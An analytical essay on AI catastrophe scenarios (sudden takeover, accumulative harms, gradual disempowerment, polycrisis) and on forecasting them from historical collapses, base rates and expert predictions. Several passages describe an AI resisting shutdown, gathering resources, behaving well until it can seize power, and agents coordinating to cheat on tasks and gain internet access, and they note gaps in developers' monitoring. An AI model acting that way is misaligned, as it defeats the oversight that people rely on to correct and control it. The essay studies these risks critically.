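Of the 325 states that show the sign, only 40 collapse, or 12 per cent. A historian who studied only the 50 collapses would find the sign in 40 of them and might think it an excellent predictor. The sign is informative, because the risk is 5 per cent for all states and 1.5 per cent for those without it, but most alarms based on it would be false. For half of them to be right, the sign would have to appear in only about 4 per cent of the states that survive.

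Repeating a test makes at least one false alarm more likely. If a test has a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm each year, and the years are independent, a safe society has a 64 per cent chance of at least one false alarm within 20 years. Anyone watching for early signs of an AI catastrophe would face the same problem.

A warning that is right 12 per cent of the time can still justify precautions that would do little harm if nothing happened, such as filling the granaries or paying off some debt, but it would be a poor reason to abandon a city.

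## Do AI catastrophe scenarios repeat the mistakes of older collapse stories?

No AI catastrophe has happened, so researchers have no past cases that show how one usually begins. Instead, they write scenarios that describe step by step how one could happen. These scenarios can go wrong in the same ways as explanations of past collapses. They may attribute everything to one cause, treat ordinary people as passive, be vague about what collapses, or assert that one event leads to another without showing how. They may also fit any evidence, as Tainter's theory nearly does.

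### A sudden takeover

In the decisive pathway, a very capable AI seizes control in one overwhelming event. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, the philosopher Kasirzadeh (2024) traces the usual argument for this pathway to two ideas. The first is that a highly intelligent system can have any goal, including a harmful or pointless one. The second is that almost any goal gives a system reasons to gather resources and avoid shutdown. In Nick Bostrom's thought experiment, an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips kills the people who might stop it and uses their bodies as raw material.

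The AI takeover scenario has a single cause, which isn't necessarily a fault, since one volcanic eruption was enough to empty southern Kyushu. Its weakest part is the account of how a superintelligent system would bring about the catastrophe. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, observes that arguments for a takeover typically don't spell out the physical steps and instead present catastrophe as the default result of building such a system. Supporters can fairly answer that a novice who plays chess against a grandmaster can predict losing without predicting the moves. But the novice knows that the grandmaster is stronger, wants to win and has a full set of pieces. Supporters need evidence that an AI would be more capable than people, would aim to take control and would have the means to do it.

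Chin compares an AI takeover to the Chilean coup of September 1973, when the army overthrew an elected government six months after the governing coalition had raised its share of the vote to 44 per cent. The coup shows how quickly a government can lose control to an organisation it relies on. But the generals already commanded soldiers, while an AI would first have to acquire an equivalent force. The dictatorship also ended after 17 years, so the coup is not a precedent for a permanent loss of control.

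### A build-up of smaller harms

Kasirzadeh thinks research on AI risk has neglected a slower route to catastrophe, which she calls accumulative. In this scenario, smaller harms from AI add up and interact until society has lost much of its resilience. A trigger then causes a collapse from which society can't recover. Historians of the Hittites make the same distinction between a vulnerability and a trigger.

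Her example is a "perfect storm" in 2040 that combines manipulation, insecurity, surveillance, erosion of trust, economic destabilisation and rights infringement. AI systems fill public debate with convincing fakes and personalised propaganda. Criminals break into household devices and use them to attack power grids, and small laboratories use AI to make deadlier pathogens. Governments watch people so closely that many stop saying what they think. Automation has eliminated nearly 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1 per cent control over 70 per cent of the world's wealth.

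The trigger is an AI-driven cyberattack on power grids across three continents. The blackouts crash the financial markets and set off riots. Years of disinformation have left people too divided and distrustful to restore order, and hospitals and communications begin to fail. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars, and the damage may become irreversible.

Kasirzadeh's scenario has several causes. Like the troubles in Cline's account of the Bronze Age collapse, they arrive together and make one another worse. She explains some of the links between them well. For instance, distrust could plausibly turn a blackout into a political crisis, and researchers could look for this effect in smaller emergencies. But she says much less about how riots and failing hospitals would lead to wars between states, or why nobody could rebuild afterwards.

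The trigger is also too large to support the argument. Kasirzadeh argues that a "modest perturbation" could bring down a weakened society, but blackouts that left billions of people without power would devastate a healthy one too. The scenario therefore doesn't show that the accumulated harms were necessary for the collapse. A better example would use a shock that we would probably survive today, such as a blackout in one country, and explain why the society of 2040 could not survive it. Tainter made this kind of comparison between Rome's recovery from Hannibal and its failure to recover from Hadrianople.

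It is also unclear what happens on the other continents. Antioch and Messina recovered because help came from places that had escaped the disaster, so a global collapse would have to stop such help. Kasirzadeh answers a related objection, that past collapses were reversible, by pointing out that the modern world is much more closely connected. She cites Covid-19, which disrupted economies everywhere. The pandemic is good evidence that a shock can spread around the world, but it doesn't suggest that the damage would be permanent, since the world economy shrank in 2020 and grew again in 2021.

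### Losing influence by degrees

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how people could gradually lose influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI replaces them in the work that these depend on. This could happen without a takeover or a triggering event, even if every AI system did what its owner asked.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that societies serve human interests for two reasons. People steer them deliberately, for example by voting or choosing what to buy. Societies also need people as workers, taxpayers and soldiers, and a society that treats them too badly eventually stops functioning. Kulveit and colleagues think the second reason matters more, and that we overlook it because we have never lived without it.

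In the United States, workers have earned about 60 per cent of national income for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of the economy. If AI can do most jobs better and more cheaply, companies that keep human staff will lose business to companies that don't. Workers and employers will also invest less in skills that AI may soon make worthless, so human abilities could decline even before AI can replace them. As people earn a smaller share of national income, their wishes have less effect on what the economy produces.

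Ideas and customs have always needed people to spread them, so a custom that ruined its community tended to disappear with it. If AI systems produced, selected and passed on much of our culture, a harmful ideology could outlast the people it harmed. People may welcome the early stages of this shift, because an AI companion can offer more patience and affection than most of them can get from anyone else.

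Governments need taxes and people to carry out their orders. Kulveit and colleagues note that states funded mainly by oil revenue depend less on their citizens and can ignore them more easily. A government funded mainly by the profits of AI companies might do the same. If AI also replaced police officers and soldiers, the government would no longer need people who might refuse to fire on a crowd.

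The state may restrain companies, and culture may restrain the state, but Kulveit and colleagues argue that each can also corrupt the others. Companies can use their profits to influence laws and public opinion, and the new laws can make them richer still. Even a sensible remedy may only replace one problem with another. If the government taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income, people can still afford to live, but they now depend on the state for money, while the state no longer depends on them for taxes. Giving the government more control over AI-made media would also give it power over what citizens believe.

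This account avoids several faults of older collapse stories. It separates the economy, culture and the state, much as Cowgill and Yoffee separated civilisations from states, and it explains why each might change. It is vaguer about who loses influence, because "humans" includes AI investors, generals and typists who have lost their jobs. Some of these people would gain a great deal of power before losing it, which would give them good reason to oppose any attempt to stop the process. Whether it continues could therefore depend on who gains first.

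Some of the links also need more support. Kulveit and colleagues give the example of the tobacco industry, which used its wealth to influence both governments and culture. It did so for decades, but many governments eventually taxed cigarettes heavily and banned most cigarette advertising. The example shows that companies can delay a correction, with great harm to the public, but not that they can prevent it forever.

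At least one later paper attributes people's loss of influence mainly to a single cause. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes a future in which AI can do most of what people can, and institutions remove human judgement from their decisions because they come to see it as slow and expensive compared with AI. The paper calls this process policy myopia and considers it "the primary mechanism" of disempowerment. The process is plausible, but people could also lose influence because they no longer earned wages or paid much tax, even if institutions still valued their judgement. Calling policy myopia the primary mechanism therefore requires showing that it matters more than the others.

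### Crises that make one another worse

The philosopher Bales (2025) takes a more modest approach in *A polycrisis threat model for AI*. He assumes that power at first remains divided among many people and institutions, and that change is slow enough for people to follow. He then makes three claims, which he considers plausible enough to investigate but doesn't try to prove: AI will cause several kinds of harm, such as cyberattacks, disinformation and unemployment; these harms will do much more damage together than separately; and the combined damage could amount to an existential catastrophe, meaning one that destroys humanity's long-term potential.

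The second claim is the most important, and Bales supports it by arguing that some harms reduce a society's ability to deal with others. Inequality may cause unrest that weakens the state. Repeated emergencies may use up money and attention, as when Covid-19 filled British hospitals and left little capacity for anything else. Rich people may not act because their wealth protects them, and disinformation may prevent the public from agreeing on what is wrong. This account is more useful than a list of dangers because researchers can look for each effect.

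Bales takes part of his evidence from theories of collapse and unrest, so his argument shares their weaknesses. He relies partly on Turchin for the link between inequality and unrest, but Turchin's forecast depended on claims about the number of elites that Georgescu's measurements did not support. He cites Diamond for the idea that rich people fail to act because they are insulated from harm. Neither source shows how often the same conditions occurred in societies that coped.

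The harms could end in catastrophe in three ways. A few people or states might gain extreme and lasting power. Competition might lead people to hand most important decisions to AI systems that pursue narrow aims, such as a company's profits, until nobody is in control. Or an AI might seize power from a society too divided to resist, which it could do with less capability than a takeover today would require. This third possibility combines the gradual and sudden scenarios, so a full explanation of it would have to include both the years of decline and the takeover.

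Bales also acknowledges that some interactions would reduce the harm. For example, a dramatic AI accident might lead to strict regulation that could prevent other harms. He sets such cases aside because he wants to study how things could go badly wrong, and he compares this to how NASA examines possible failures of a space mission. This is a reasonable way to find dangers, but an engineer who wanted to know whether a fault would destroy a spacecraft would also have to consider its backup systems.

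Leaving them out can change the result a great deal. Suppose that a harm of size 1 leads, through its effects on society, to a further harm of size g, which leads to another of size g², and so on. If g is less than 1, the total is

1 + g + g² + … = 1 / (1 − g).

Suppose each round of harm causes another round 90% as large. The total harm is then ten times the original. If public opposition and new laws reduce that figure to 50%, the total is only twice the original. If each round is at least as large as the one before, the total keeps growing until something else stops it. Showing that harms reinforce one another therefore doesn't show that they end in catastrophe, because that depends on how strong the reinforcement is after people have responded.

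### Where is the resistance?

The fullest critique of the gradual scenarios concerns how people respond. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) examines the accounts of Kasirzadeh and of Kulveit and colleagues. He says these accounts include only reinforcing feedback, in which a change sets off effects that make it larger, and omit balancing feedback, in which the effects work against the change. He also criticizes them for presenting the public as a "passive recipient" of AI and for assuming that AI will spread in much the same way everywhere.

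Jedlička thinks history makes a smooth slide into disempowerment unlikely. English textile workers known as Luddites broke machines in 1811–1812, and farm labourers attacked threshing machines in the Swing Riots of the 1830s. People also react to what they believe about a technology. A rumour can ruin a sound bank if it leads enough customers to withdraw their money. Similarly, the expectation of very powerful AI could provoke a movement strong enough to prevent it. Jedlička calls this a "social singularity", the point at which reactions to the expected technology redirect its development.

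His description of the two papers is only partly accurate. In Kasirzadeh's scenario, citizens do resist increased surveillance, but governments respond by increasing it further. The line in her diagram of accumulating risk zigzags to allow for what she calls "local recoveries", and a note refers to a threshold beyond which negative (balancing) feedback can no longer contain the damage. Her scenario also splits the world into American-led and Chinese-led blocs with separate technology and finance, so it isn't uniform.

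The charge fits Kulveit and colleagues even less well. Their whole argument is about why balancing feedback might stop working. They discuss strikes, boycotts, protests and revolution, and ask whether people would notice what was happening and act together to stop it. They recommend taxes on AI and limits on its autonomy, though they expect these to be mostly stopgaps. They consider that some countries might hold back, but fear that those countries would fall behind economically. Jedlička himself acknowledges in passing that they discuss conflict and expect AI security forces to suppress a revolt.

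A narrower version of his criticism still holds. In both papers, resistance mostly fails, makes things worse or causes a short delay. Neither paper discusses at length what would happen if resistance succeeded for twenty years, or in half the world. Jedlička expects the European Union, with its tradition of protecting workers, to handle job losses differently from the United States. Historians have found such differences essential. Uxmal and Chichén Itzá, for example, went through the same droughts with different results.

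His criticism applies more fully to other work, such as Ishizaki and Sugiyama's model of self-improving AI. He quotes their statement that the model "operates under the assumption of no external disruptions" apart from limited resources. Because the model assumes that nobody will interfere, it can't be used to predict whether anybody would.

Jedlička's own account is also hard to test, because almost any future would fit it. A social singularity might stop AI, or people might ignore the warnings and AI might advance anyway. Governments might suppress a revolt and strengthen the existing order. He also allows that events could follow the gradual scenarios for a long time before unrest broke out. He admits that he hasn't worked out under what conditions each social mechanism would be decisive. He warns, too, against assuming that societies will correct themselves just because they often have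 before, since we would not be here to discuss it if they had failed badly enough.

*The Evolutionary Dynamics of AI, Politicization, Contestation, and Trust in Science Funding* (2026) suggests what more precise work could look like. It models a funding agency that replaces expert reviewers with AI while scientists decide whether to resist. In the standard version and in one where the agency is open about the change, resistance fades to almost nothing and AI use reaches its ceiling of 0.85. Under another set of assumptions, resistance spreads to everyone, and the resulting strain on the budget holds AI use to about 0.06. Like the model of elites and commoners, it can't show which outcome is likely, but it states the conditions that lead to each, and researchers could check them.

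### What if nobody needs your work?

The best reply to Jedlička is that AI may take away the ways people resisted in the past. A strike works because an employer loses money when the staff stay at home, and mass desertion works because an army needs soldiers. If AI can replace both workers and soldiers, refusing to work or fight does little harm to those in power. Even the Luddites, who were losing particular jobs to machines, lived in a country that needed plenty of other labour.

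The computer scientist David Duvenaud, a co-author of *Gradual Disempowerment*, made this case in a 2025 interview with Rob Wiblin. In his view, Western states have treated people well for the last two or three centuries because they needed them. He expects voters to object to automation and politicians to promise to stop it, but thinks competition will leave governments no workable way to do so. People without jobs would also have far more time to protest. If 30 or 40 per cent of the population could block roads all day, he argues, no state could be as tolerant of protest as it is now, so governments would restrict it.

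Wiblin noticed a tension here, since people seem to become more troublesome just as they lose their power. The two claims can be consistent if they apply at different times. People might be able to threaten the state for some years after they lose their jobs and before AI can police them. That period would matter most, and Jedlička argues that the scenarios neglect it.

The historical part of the reply is too simple. The late Roman Empire depended on its farmers yet treated them harshly. Being needed protects people only if they can also refuse or leave. Pensioners do little paid work, but many democracies support them well because they vote and most workers expect to grow old. Norway was already a democracy when it found oil and has remained one, although it still taxes its citizens. So institutions that people set up while they have bargaining power may last after they lose some of it.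 Nobody knows whether those institutions would last if nearly everyone lost that power.

Some resistance doesn't rely on withholding labour. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (2025) cites the Dutch campaign against SyRI, a government system that searched for signs of benefit fraud until a court halted it in 2020. The paper argues that public movements can correct automated government in a way that no internal check can, though it adds that states often resist such movements. The campaigners needed judges who would hear the case and a government that would obey the ruling.

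Another reply is that resistance may never begin. *Memetic Capture* (2026) argues that people can recognise a loss of economic or political power, but not a gradual change in what they want. If AI influences our tastes and values, we may feel no loss. This could be true, but it is hard to test, because contented people would look the same whether AI had captured their culture or improved it. Researchers could make some progress by asking the same people about their values before and after years of heavy AI use, and comparing them with people who used it little.

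### Voters and data centres in 2026

The results of the November 2026 US midterm elections show that people have not been passive so far. Mills (2026) reports in *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown* that opponents of data centres, which house the computers AI runs on, won 40 of 41 local ballot contests. *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (PBS News, 2026) reports that Democrats who took a hard line on data centres won the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia after long periods of Republican control.

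Kulveit and colleagues expect AI companies to use their wealth to influence policy. The companies' allies tried this in the 2026 midterms, but Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, reports that these well-funded pro-AI groups struggled to turn their spending into victories. This is evidence that wealth does not quickly and easily become political control, though lobbying between elections may work better than campaign spending.

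It is less clear how much AI affected the results. *Blue Tsunami's Clearest Takeaway* (Mansoor, 2026) presents hatred of data centres as the main lesson of the election, but Mills quotes a Republican pollster whose survey put AI last among the issues that drove people's votes, at 1 per cent. Democrats also won control of Congress, so candidates who opposed data centres may have won mainly because it was a good year for their party. The local contests are better evidence because people voted on development directly. But such questions tend to reach the ballot where opponents have already organised, so 40 wins out of 41 don't mean that nearly every town would vote the same way.

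Garekar (2026), in *An unexpected tech issue is driving voter anger in US battleground states*, links the voters' anger to rising utility bills and fears about jobs. People can see a data centre and vote against it, but it would be much harder to organise a vote against a manager's growing reliance on AI advice or a teenager's attachment to an AI companion. And if one county rejects a data centre, the company may build it in another, and people in both may use as much AI as before.

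Still, some of the anger was about losing influence. At a *Newsweek* event described by Mills, an adviser to Democratic campaigns said voters felt that the world was changing faster and was "less and less in their control", rather than being angry about any one thing AI was doing. This counts against the view that people won't notice gradual disempowerment. But noticing it may not be enough. Duvenaud predicted this combination of angry voters and sympathetic politicians. He also predicted that the politicians would fail to deliver, which can't be tested until the new governors and members of Congress take office in January.

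The elections can't settle the main disagreement, which is about what happens once the need for human labour has largely gone. Most American adults still depend on wages, or on pensions that workers' taxes help to pay for, and companies and governments still need workers. Jedlička would expect resistance under those conditions, and so would Kulveit and colleagues.

### What would count against these scenarios?

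Kasirzadeh's zigzag line shows how easily a scenario can accommodate contrary evidence. If every recovery is only local, no amount of good news counts against the long-term trend. She acknowledges the objection that her account may be too complex to help anyone predict events, but replies that the complexity is an advantage because it makes the account realistic. Realism is a reason to include many causes, but anyone defending the account still needs to say what it rules out and, since it allows for both decline and recovery, which would be more common.

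Kulveit and colleagues do better because they propose things to measure, including the shares of national income that go to labour and to AI, the fraction of major company decisions that AI makes, and how much democratic procedures still affect what governments do. But they don't say what values would show they were wrong, and they list where any point of no return lies as an open question. They also warn that an economy could look healthy while people lost control of it, so growth alone would not count against their argument.

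The table suggests a finding that would count against each account. None of the four writers or teams proposed these tests in this form.

| Account | What drives it | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Sudden takeover | A very capable AI pursues a goal that people did not intend | The most capable systems keep accepting correction and shutdown, even when they could avoid them |
| Kasirzadeh | Small harms weaken society until a trigger breaks it | As AI spreads, shocks of the same size do less damage and recovery gets faster |
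| Bales | Each harm leaves society less able to deal with the others | Societies that have dealt with one AI harm usually handle the next one better |
| Kulveit and colleagues | Institutions stop needing people | People keep winning and enforcing limits on AI after labour's share of income has fallen a long way |

The test for a sudden takeover is the hardest to trust, because a system that intended to seize power later would have a reason to behave well until then. METR found gaps in OpenAI's monitoring, so even developers may not see everything their systems do. The other three tests would take years, but researchers could start collecting the data now. For the last test, they could record how often voters and courts impose limits on AI and whether companies obey them, starting with the ballot contests of 2026. If the limits fail as often while human labour is still valuable as they do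 after it loses its value, the loss of bargaining power isn't the reason.

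## What can the historical record contribute to forecasts of AI catastrophe?

Governments have to make decisions about AI long before such tests are complete, so they need an estimate of the danger now. Forecasters usually start from a base rate, which is how often the event happened in comparable past cases. They call these cases the reference class, and the choice of class can affect the forecast more than any later calculation.

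Forecasts based on the historical record differ depending on whether the event is the end of a state, a global collapse or human extinction. If states last about 200 years on average, a forecaster who treats the modern world as one more state would give it about a 5 per cent chance of ending in the next ten years. The record contains no collapse that affected the whole world. A forecaster who counts the years that humans have existed may conclude that the natural risk of extinction is at most about 0.01 per cent a decade.

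### When is a comparison with the past fair?

Many people pick one past case that looks like the present. HistoryExtra's *Does history really repeat itself?* (2026) notes that in 1990 a Kentish newspaper called protests against the British poll tax a re-enactment of the Peasants' Revolt of 1381, and that critics of the European Union like to compare it with Rome during its fall. Such parallels are easy to find because anyone who already has an ending in mind can choose a case that ended that way.

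A reference class leaves less room for choosing cases to fit a conclusion. The forecaster has to select cases by a rule, without looking at how they ended, and include the societies that survived. The cases must also resemble the present in the factors that produce the risk.

Past collapses meet that last condition for some questions. City dwellers without food still have to leave or starve, and unpaid officials still stop working. The past is therefore a reasonable guide to how people cope once their food supply or government has failed. It is a much poorer guide to how often AI will cause such failures or how far they will spread, because the modern world differs from earlier societies in ways that affect both.

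### Which way do the differences push the risk?

The speed of AI failures mostly raises the risk of catastrophe. Past collapses typically took decades, while a fault in a widely used AI system could reach all its users within hours. People would have less time to find the cause and respond, although a blackout is harder to overlook than the slow erosion of Hittite fields. Speed matters less for gradual disempowerment, where the danger is that people get used to each small change.

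A connected world economy makes small failures rarer and total failure more likely. Suppose the world has ten regions, each with a 1 per cent chance of failing in a given year. If they fail independently, there is about a 10 per cent chance that at least one fails and almost no chance that all ten do. If they always fail together, the chance of any failure drops to 1 per cent, but all ten regions then fail at once. The real world is somewhere in between, and trade often helps, as when Baltic grain fed other parts of Europe. AI could link regions even where trade does not. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that if essential institutions depend on the same models or infrastructure, their failures may become correlated.

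The world as a whole also has no neighbours, so it can't be conquered from outside, which is one of the most common ways for a state to end. A global collapse would probably last longer than a local one, though, because nobody outside could send help. There is good reason to think extinction is much less likely than collapse, because people live almost everywhere. *Extinction of the human species*, a review of the possible causes, notes that a catastrophe would have to kill virtually everyone across a wide range of environments and leave any survivors unable to support themselves or reproduce.

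Unlike a drought, AI can also act, and a system with its own goals might work around each new safeguard. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (Yudkowsky, So8res and Sabien, 2026) describes groups of AI agents that coordinated in 2026 to cheat on tasks and gain internet access. The ability to act raises the risk and makes a scattered population less of a protection, since a remote island is safer from a blackout than from an enemy looking for survivors. The closest historical parallels are invading armies and disloyal generals, which ended many states.

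Better records and science lower the risk from old dangers. The Pueblo farmers had no vaccines, no satellite forecasts and no written history of earlier droughts. But science also produced nuclear weapons, and *Extinction of the human species* predicts that further breakthroughs will make even more destructive weapons possible. Research on AI is both the source of the danger and the main defence against it, so it could raise or lower the overall risk.

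Nobody has measured the size of these effects, so we cannot use them to correct a base rate. But they suggest that rates from past states will be too high for local failures and too low for global ones.

### How much does a clean record prove?

The world has never had a global collapse, and an old formula turns that fact into a probability. The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace devised the rule of succession in the eighteenth century. If an event has happened s times in n trials, the chance that it happens in the next trial is

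(s + 1) / (n + 2).

The rule assumes that the underlying rate never changes and that every possible rate was equally likely before anyone collected evidence. For an event that has never happened, s is 0, and the chance that it happens at least once in the next m years is m / (n + m + 1).

| Start of the record | Years without a global collapse | Next year | Next decade | Next century |
|---|---|---|---|---|
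| Early states | 5,000 | 0.02 per cent | 0.2 per cent | 2 per cent |
| Industrial world economy | 200 | 0.5 per cent | 5 per cent | 33 per cent |
| First nuclear weapons, 1945 | 81 | 1.2 per cent | 11 per cent | 55 per cent |
| Release of ChatGPT, 2022 | 4 | 17 per cent | 67 per cent | 95 per cent |

Every row assumes a record with no global collapse, yet the estimates for the next decade range from 0.2 to 67 per cent. The high figure in the bottom row is no reason for panic, because it comes mainly from the rule's starting assumption. With no record at all, the rule would put the chance at 91 per cent, and four years are too few to lower it far. The low figure in the top row offers little reassurance, since for most of those 5,000 years there was no global society to collapse, and a disaster in China could not have brought down the cities of Peru.

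The historical record can help rule out some levels of risk. If the industrial world had faced a 10 per cent risk of collapse every decade for 200 years, it would have had only a 12 per cent chance of surviving until now. Its survival is therefore some evidence, though not strong evidence, against a constant risk of that size. But if a new risk of the same size, such as one from AI, began in 2022, the chance of surviving it until now would be 96 per cent, so survival is almost no evidence against it.

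### Does our long survival show that we are safe?

Humans have survived for much longer than states have existed. Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, used this to limit the natural risk of extinction. If the yearly risk is μ, the chance of surviving for t years is

e^(−μt).

Our species is at least 200,000 years old. If its yearly risk of extinction had been 1 in 87,000, it would have had only a one-in-ten chance of lasting that long, so the true risk is probably lower. At 1 in 14,000, the chance would have been about one in a million.

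This calculation may be biased because only survivors can do it. Even if nearly all species like ours died young, the lucky exception would look back on a long history. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tested for this bias by adding a step that a species must take, such as inventing science, before it can study its past. If the step can happen at any time by chance, the bias is small, and the limit loosens only from 1 in 87,000 to about 1 in 53,000. This is because, where the risk of extinction is high, the few species that take the step in time mostly take it early, so they look back on a short history. Survival would be uninformative only if the step always took a fixed and very long time, which Snyder-Beattie and colleagues find implausible.

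The argument is sound for dangers that have stayed the same or diminished. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues say it offers no guarantee against dangers our ancestors did not face, such as nuclear war. AI is also one of these dangers, so these figures are not evidence that AI is safe.

*Assessing Natural Global Catastrophic Risks* (Baum, 2023) goes further, concluding that deep human history provides little insight even into today's natural risks. The harm from a hazard depends on what it strikes. Solar storms are probably about as common now as in the Stone Age, but foragers had no power grids for a storm to destroy. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues accept part of this argument, noting that modern technology could spread a natural disease further.

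Baum's challenge is most convincing for collapse. The survival of foragers through a volcanic winter is evidence that people can survive one, but not that a civilisation would, because the foragers had no civilisation. The long record still has some value for estimating extinction risk. For natural hazards to pose even a 1 per cent annual risk of extinction, modern life would have to have made them hundreds of times deadlier to our species. People also now live in more places than ever, which should make extinction less likely.

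### How have forecasts about AI fared?

The rate of AI catastrophe can't be estimated from the distant past, so people often rely on expert judgement. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored 18 months of predictions about AI progress, including his own. Superforecasters, who have the best record of predicting world events, underestimated progress the most, along with the general public. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. Only the leaders of AI companies were generally too optimistic, and only slightly. What they expected within six months tended to take six to eighteen months.

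| Subject | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics | Todd: 32 per cent by the end of 2026 | 94 per cent by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23 per cent by the end of 2026 | 53 per cent by the end of 2025 |
| Length of software task that AI completes 80 per cent of the time | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
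| Combined yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves a famous open problem in mathematics | Over 1,000 AI researchers: about 2054 (median) | September 2026 |
| Large effects on economic output and employment | Most forecasters: none yet | None yet |

Todd's forecasts for both tests were higher than most people's but still far too low. He gives two reasons. AI had begun to improve faster in 2024, and he forecast a pace about halfway between the old trend and the new one, but the faster trend continued. He also underestimated how quickly a low score can rise. On these tests, going from 2 to 4 per cent is as big a step as going from 10 to 20.

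A different choice of forecasts gives almost the opposite result. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks what it calls the loudest public predictions. Of the five it had settled by September 2026, only one was correct, the prediction that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The failures included predictions that AI would make radiologists obsolete and that it would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions (2026) includes older failures. In 1965 the economist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man could do. In 1970 Marvin Minsky, another pioneer, predicted that machines would reach average human intelligence in three to eight years.

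These collections can all be accurate. Bold predictions attract attention, and those about AI usually name an early date. An archive that accepts only failed predictions selects entirely on the outcome. Todd's questions are better evidence about ordinary forecasts, because many came from a panel that had set them in advance. But most of them measure the same burst of progress, so they amount to far fewer independent tests than the table suggests.

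### Why accuracy about capabilities is not enough

Todd's results concern test scores, revenue and use, not catastrophes. A catastrophe also requires that people give capable systems access to something important, that safeguards fail, that the damage spreads and that nobody can repair it. Sienicki and Sienicki insist that evidence for one step does not support the whole pathway.

Suppose two forecasters both think there is a 90 per cent chance of extremely capable AI by 2036. One gives such AI a 1 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, and the other gives it 20 per cent, so their overall estimates are 0.9 and 18 per cent. Both could correctly predict every AI test score for the next ten years and still disagree just as much about how likely such AI is to cause a catastrophe.

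It is also unclear whether past forecasting mistakes should raise or lower an estimate of the risk. People who underrated AI's abilities may have underrated its dangers too, and they have certainly overestimated how much time there is to prepare. But forecasters who expected much slower progress in mathematics than occurred were right that output and employment would hardly change. So far AI has changed society more slowly than it has improved at tests. Forecasters also improve by seeing their errors, as Todd did early on, but they can't get that feedback on forecasts of extinction.

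### Ten per cent and a list of failed prophecies

Evan Hubinger leads research at the AI company Anthropic on alignment, which means making AI systems pursue the goals that people intend. In September 2026 he gave his own estimate of the chance that AI will kill all humans, which Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) reports as ">10% within the next decade". He added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to find one.

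Hubinger called the risk from present models low, but Gaydio reports that he was worried about AI building a smarter version of itself, which he said was "happening faster than we thought". Todd's findings support his claim about the pace. Hubinger is also in a good position to know whether his own company has a plan. But GDN Online notes that he did not spell out how AI might wipe people out. Working at Anthropic gives him no special knowledge of how an unaligned system could do that, because it depends on armies, power grids and farms as well as software.

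Gold (2026), in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, objects to putting any number on the risk. Readers assume that an expert's figure rests on expertise, yet no field has a record of predicting extinction by AI. Gold is right about the missing record, but vague words hide disagreement, because one person's "serious risk" may be 0.5 per cent and another's 50. Hubinger's figure of "more than 10 per cent" is useful as long as people treat it as one informed person's judgement and not as a measurement, though it is imprecise because it covers both 11 and 90.

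The senior staff at Anthropic may also be a biased sample. Another researcher there has said publicly that more senior employees tend to be more concerned. This may be because they know more, or because people who were already worried about AI joined early and rose as the company grew.

In *Artificial Intelligence and the persistent survival of cosmic alarmism*, the political scientist John Mueller (2026) lists earlier warnings like those about AI catastrophe. After the First World War, a British prime minister said the next war would wipe out European civilisation. H. G. Wells thought the end of life was close at hand, an American ambassador was certain of war with the Soviet Union, and the historian Arnold Toynbee expected a war worse than that of 1939–45. In 1979 the political scientist Hans Morgenthau thought nuclear war unavoidable. Mueller also includes the claim in a 1982 best-seller,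 *The Fate of the Earth*, that people would soon have to choose between destruction and giving up nuclear weapons.

The list gives reason to distrust confident prophets, but it is weak evidence about AI. No one would be left to add a correct prophecy of human extinction, so the list would look the same whether the danger had been tiny or large. It also doesn't show how many warnings about lesser disasters came true. The prime minister was wrong about civilisation, but the next war did come, and it killed tens of millions of people.

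Six failed prophecies are also a very small sample. By the rule of succession, the chance that a seventh such prophecy comes true is (0 + 1) / (6 + 2), or 12.5 per cent, slightly higher than the minimum Hubinger gave. That figure is unreliable because most of the six concerned the same possible war and none concerned AI. A hundred independent failures would lower it to about 1 per cent, but Mueller would have to find them and choose them without regard to whether they had failed.

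Mueller also infers from the peaceful end of the Cold War that the international system was quite stable. *When Communication Enables Catastrophe*, a model of nuclear risk, estimates that a civilisation with its weapons on high alert faces a yearly risk of between 0.1 and 1 per cent. Even at the higher rate, the world would still have had a 66 per cent chance of getting through the 42 years from the first Soviet bomb to the end of the Soviet Union. The outcome therefore fits a dangerous system with some luck nearly as well as it fits a stable one. If fear of war made leaders more careful, the warnings may also have helped prevent the war they predicted.

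Mueller's best point is about Hubinger's estimate. If people are still here in 2036, he writes, the alarmists can say that they were 90 per cent right. He is correct that survival would prove little. Suppose we now think it equally likely that the true risk of extinction over the decade is 10 per cent or 0.1 per cent. After ten years without extinction, our confidence in the higher figure should fall only from 50 to 47 per cent, so sceptics could not claim that survival had vindicated them either. To learn which side is right before it is too late, we need forecasts of smaller events whose outcomes we will know sooner.

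### Turning the historians' cautions into a forecast

Most disputes about past collapses became clearer once someone specified what had collapsed and when. A forecast should likewise specify what unit would collapse, what function it would lose, how much of that function, and by what date.

Surveys about AI often leave these out. For *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks*, Gruetzemacher, Pilditch and colleagues (2024) surveyed 118 AI experts and 396 American voters in October 2023. Among other things, they asked how likely it was that "advanced AI will cause the collapse of human civilization resulting in global anarchy". They gave the example of people losing control of an automated food supply, leading to mass famine and so many deaths that governments cannot continue.

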